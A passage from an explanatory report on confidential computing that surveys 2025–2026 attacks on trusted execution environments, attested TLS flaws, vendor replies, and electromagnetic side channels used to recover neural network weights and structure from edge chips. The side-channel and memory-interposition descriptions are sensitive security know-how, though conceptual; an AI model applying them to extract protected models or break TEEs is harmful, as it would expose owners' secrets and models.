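*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) explains why the seven methods it analyses allow this. All seven make the server attest during connection setup, before the two sides have derived the key that will encrypt the client's data, so the attestation cannot be tied to that key. Sardar and colleagues recommend attesting immediately after setup, when the key exists.

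The remedy needs no new chips, and some suppliers have adopted it. Privasys moved its software to the later form of attestation on 4 September 2026; the draft standard had been withdrawn in July. In September, Sardar and colleagues listed Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI system as still vulnerable. Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, agrees about the flaw in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* but objects to headlines saying that the core of confidential computing is broken. Anjuna has a commercial interest in that view, but it is right that a better protocol can solve this problem, although no protocol can repair the memory encryption.

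### The vendors' replies

The table compares the attacks of 2025 and 2026 by the access they require and the state of the fixes in early December 2026.

| Attack | Access needed | What is lost | Vendor's reply | State of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Board on DDR4 memory | Secrecy and attestation on SGX | Intel: out of scope | A full fix needs new encryption hardware |
| Battering RAM | Board on DDR4 memory; control of the server's software | Secrecy and integrity on SGX; attestation on SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD: out of scope | As for WireTap |
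| TEE.fail | Board on DDR5 memory | Secrecy and attestation on Intel and AMD servers; attestation of Nvidia GPUs | Intel and AMD: out of scope | AMD plans none |
| DDRop | Board on DDR5 memory; control of the server's software | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on TDX; integrity on SEV-SNP | Intel and AMD knew before publication; both exclude physical attacks | A full fix needs hardware that checks freshness |
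| Mior | Control of hypervisor and BIOS; a device such as a graphics card | Secrecy, integrity and attestation on SEV-SNP | AMD issued fixes | Security firmware dated August; firmware for server makers due in December |
| SKYFALL | Control of the hypervisor | Secrecy on SEV-SNP | AMD issued fixes | Processor update dated August; firmware for server makers due in November |
| Diverted and relayed connections | Control of the network; for a relay, also a key leaked from a genuine TEE | Attestation, and with it the secrecy of what the client sends | Several suppliers acknowledged the flaw | Some have changed protocol; Contrast and Meta's system had not by September |

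Intel and AMD treat physical attacks differently from other attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to a KU Leuven report on the kind of redirection that Battering RAM uses. Intel likewise said that TEE.fail did not change its position.

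AMD has made an exception where an update could help. Researchers with physical access found a way to run their own code on the security processor, and AMD issued fixes in December 2025 even though it called the attack outside its threat model, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. The policy therefore seems to reflect what the company can reasonably fix, as well as what it has promised.

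Official severity scores are a poor guide to the seriousness of attacks on TEEs, because the scoring system reduces the score of an attack that requires administrator privileges. That makes sense on an ordinary computer, where an administrator can already do almost anything, but a TEE is supposed to exclude the administrator. This weakens the comparison Sardar and colleagues make between their relay attack, which scores 7.5 out of 10, and Fabricked, which scores 5.9, when they conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing.

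Researchers and vendors can judge the same attack very differently. *StackWarp* presents an attack that lets a hypervisor manipulate a protected machine's running program, and describes it as "fully breaking integrity". AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates its severity at 3.2 or 4.6, depending on the version of the scale. TEE.fail has no score, presumably because neither vendor regards it as a vulnerability in its product.

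### What edge chips give off

DDRop does not threaten ordinary phones and laptops. Its board fits between a server's processor and a removable memory module, which phones lack. Phones have other weaknesses, however, including memory that may not be encrypted.

An attacker can also measure the faint electromagnetic signals a chip emits while it works. The signals vary with the numbers the chip is handling, for instance with how many 1s those numbers have in binary. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a secret weight is 3 or 5, and knows that the chip multiplies it by 1, 3 and 5 in turn.

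| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1s in binary | Product if the weight is 5 | 1s in binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 15 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 4 | 25 | 3 |

If the signal is weak for the first two inputs and strong for the third, the weight is probably 3. Real measurements are noisy, so an attacker has to average or compare many of them. Memory access controls don't prevent this, because the attacker never reads the memory.

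BarraCUDA, by Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues, applied this kind of analysis to the graphics processors in Nvidia's Jetson boards, which companies put in robots and cameras. The researchers recovered weights from image recognition networks. To do this, they had to keep a probe close to the chip and run the network many times on known inputs. A phone's owner could easily run a network this way, since the owner supplies the inputs, but would need skill and laboratory equipment to probe the chip.

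*TPUXtract*, published in December 2024 by Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, recovered the structure of networks instead of their weights. The researchers attacked Google's Edge TPU, a small neural accelerator, on a Coral development board. They worked through the network's layers in order, recording each layer's signals and comparing them with signals from layers whose settings they knew. They identified settings such as layer type and size with 99.91% accuracy.

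Knowing the structure removes one obstacle to copying a model, because the thief can choose a surrogate or public model of the same design. The thief still does not have the trained model. The 2023 benchmark of partition schemes assumed that the attacker could work out the structure, and *TPUXtract* makes this assumption more realistic for networks that run on a closed accelerator.

Neither study attacked a model inside a TEE, and both used boards that are easier to probe than a phone, which has other chips running at the same time in a crowded case. The size of the model is another obstacle, since recovering 3 billion weights at one per second would take 95 years. A real attack could be much faster because one recording contains signals from many weights, but nobody is publicly known to have copied a phone's language model this way.

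Designs that keep only a small part of a model secret may be easier targets. TEESlice puts a few percent of the computation in the TEE, and a scheme like ArrowCloak relies on a comparatively short list of secret numbers. An attacker who can measure the TEE while it runs would have to recover only the secret part, since everything else is already readable. The studies of these designs did not test this.

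Phones are also vulnerable to attacks that disturb the chip instead of just observing it. In December 2025 Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, reported that its engineers had taken full control of a MediaTek phone processor by aiming electromagnetic pulses at it during startup. Most attempts failed, but the engineers could retry until one worked, usually within minutes. The flaw was in code built permanently into the chip. MediaTek responded much as Intel and AMD had, saying that such attacks were out of scope for a consumer product.

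### Who can accept the exclusion of physical attacks

Chip makers have a fair case for excluding some attacks from the protection they offer. Fully protecting a server's memory would reduce speed and capacity that most customers would rather keep, and Intel and AMD state the exclusion in public documents. Whether a customer can accept it depends on who has the machine.

A company that runs its own servers in a guarded building can reasonably accept it. The company mainly fears intruders who come in over the network, and a TEE is a real additional barrier against them if the company installs the updates. But the guards protect only the machines inside, so the company's verifier should also check that a chip belongs to the company.

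Excluding physical attacks is harder to accept on a rented server, because cloud companies offer confidential computing as protection from themselves and they have physical access to the hardware. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several people who might use that access, including technicians, someone who tampers with the hardware during delivery, and a government that compels the provider to cooperate. A TEE still helps against individual employees, but customers who worry about the provider's management or a government have little to rely on besides the provider's word. People who use Google's attested training or Meta's Private Processing are in a similar position.

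Excluding physical attacks leaves out the most important attacker for a model on a phone, the phone's owner. The same is true of a server in a customer's factory or hospital if the supplier distrusts the customer. The exclusion is still reasonable when the TEE only has to keep out a malicious app, which has no physical access to the hardware. A company that uses a TEE to hide a model from the device's owner has to assume that a skilled owner will eventually break into the TEE, and to consider whether the model is worth the effort to that owner.
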